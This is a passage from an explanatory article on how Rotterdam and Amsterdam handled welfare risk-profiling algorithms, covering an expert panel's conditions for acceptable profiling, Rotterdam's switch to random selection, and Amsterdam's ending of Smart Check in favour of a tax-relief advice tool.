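Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit, later asked a panel of experts whether such profiling could ever be acceptable. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, answered that it could, under strict conditions. The panel judged boosted trees like Rotterdam's too complex to explain, and advised cities to combine profiling with random samples so that a model's past selections don't keep reinforcing its later ones. The panel would bar gender, postcode and number of children as criteria but allow age, which Amsterdam had removed.

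The panel also thought more profiling is acceptable when its purpose is to help people than when it is to catch them. Rotterdam has insisted that its re-examinations are routine conversations, not fraud investigations. El Aazani and colleagues accept that this is formally correct, but report that people can experience an invitation as an accusation. Whether the letter is an invitation or an accusation presumably depends on what happens to someone who has made a mistake.

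### What the cities did next

Rotterdam replaced its model with random selection and began developing a successor. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (January 2023) describes plans for an explainable model trained only on people the city had selected at random. This would have addressed the mismatch that hurt Amsterdam, because a random sample has roughly the same base rate and mix of people as the population the model will score.

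Rotterdam can't know whether welfare recipients it never examined had made errors. It therefore couldn't have trained its old model on all recipients, as Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*, an article for Dutch local government, suggests it should have. Random samples are the realistic way to learn about everyone. They don't remove bias from the officials' verdicts, but Rotterdam reduced one source of it by not telling the official who conducts a re-examination whether the algorithm or chance had selected the person.

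The city did not put the successor into use in 2023 as planned. Answering a council member's questions that September, it confirmed that it had paused development and had last used the old algorithm in 2021 (Gemeente Rotterdam, *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers*, 2023). A letter from Gemeente Rotterdam (2025) sets out new rules for governing AI and algorithms across the city's departments.

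Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Bodaar told the journalists that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, and the Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use.

The city still uses an algorithm for people on low incomes. Since July 2025, the tool described in the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* has picked out requests for municipal tax relief that qualify, and a member of staff makes the final decision. This is closer to what de Zwart had asked for, although it helps only people who have already applied. Its errors also have different consequences, since an applicant it wrongly passes over may miss out on money but isn't investigated.
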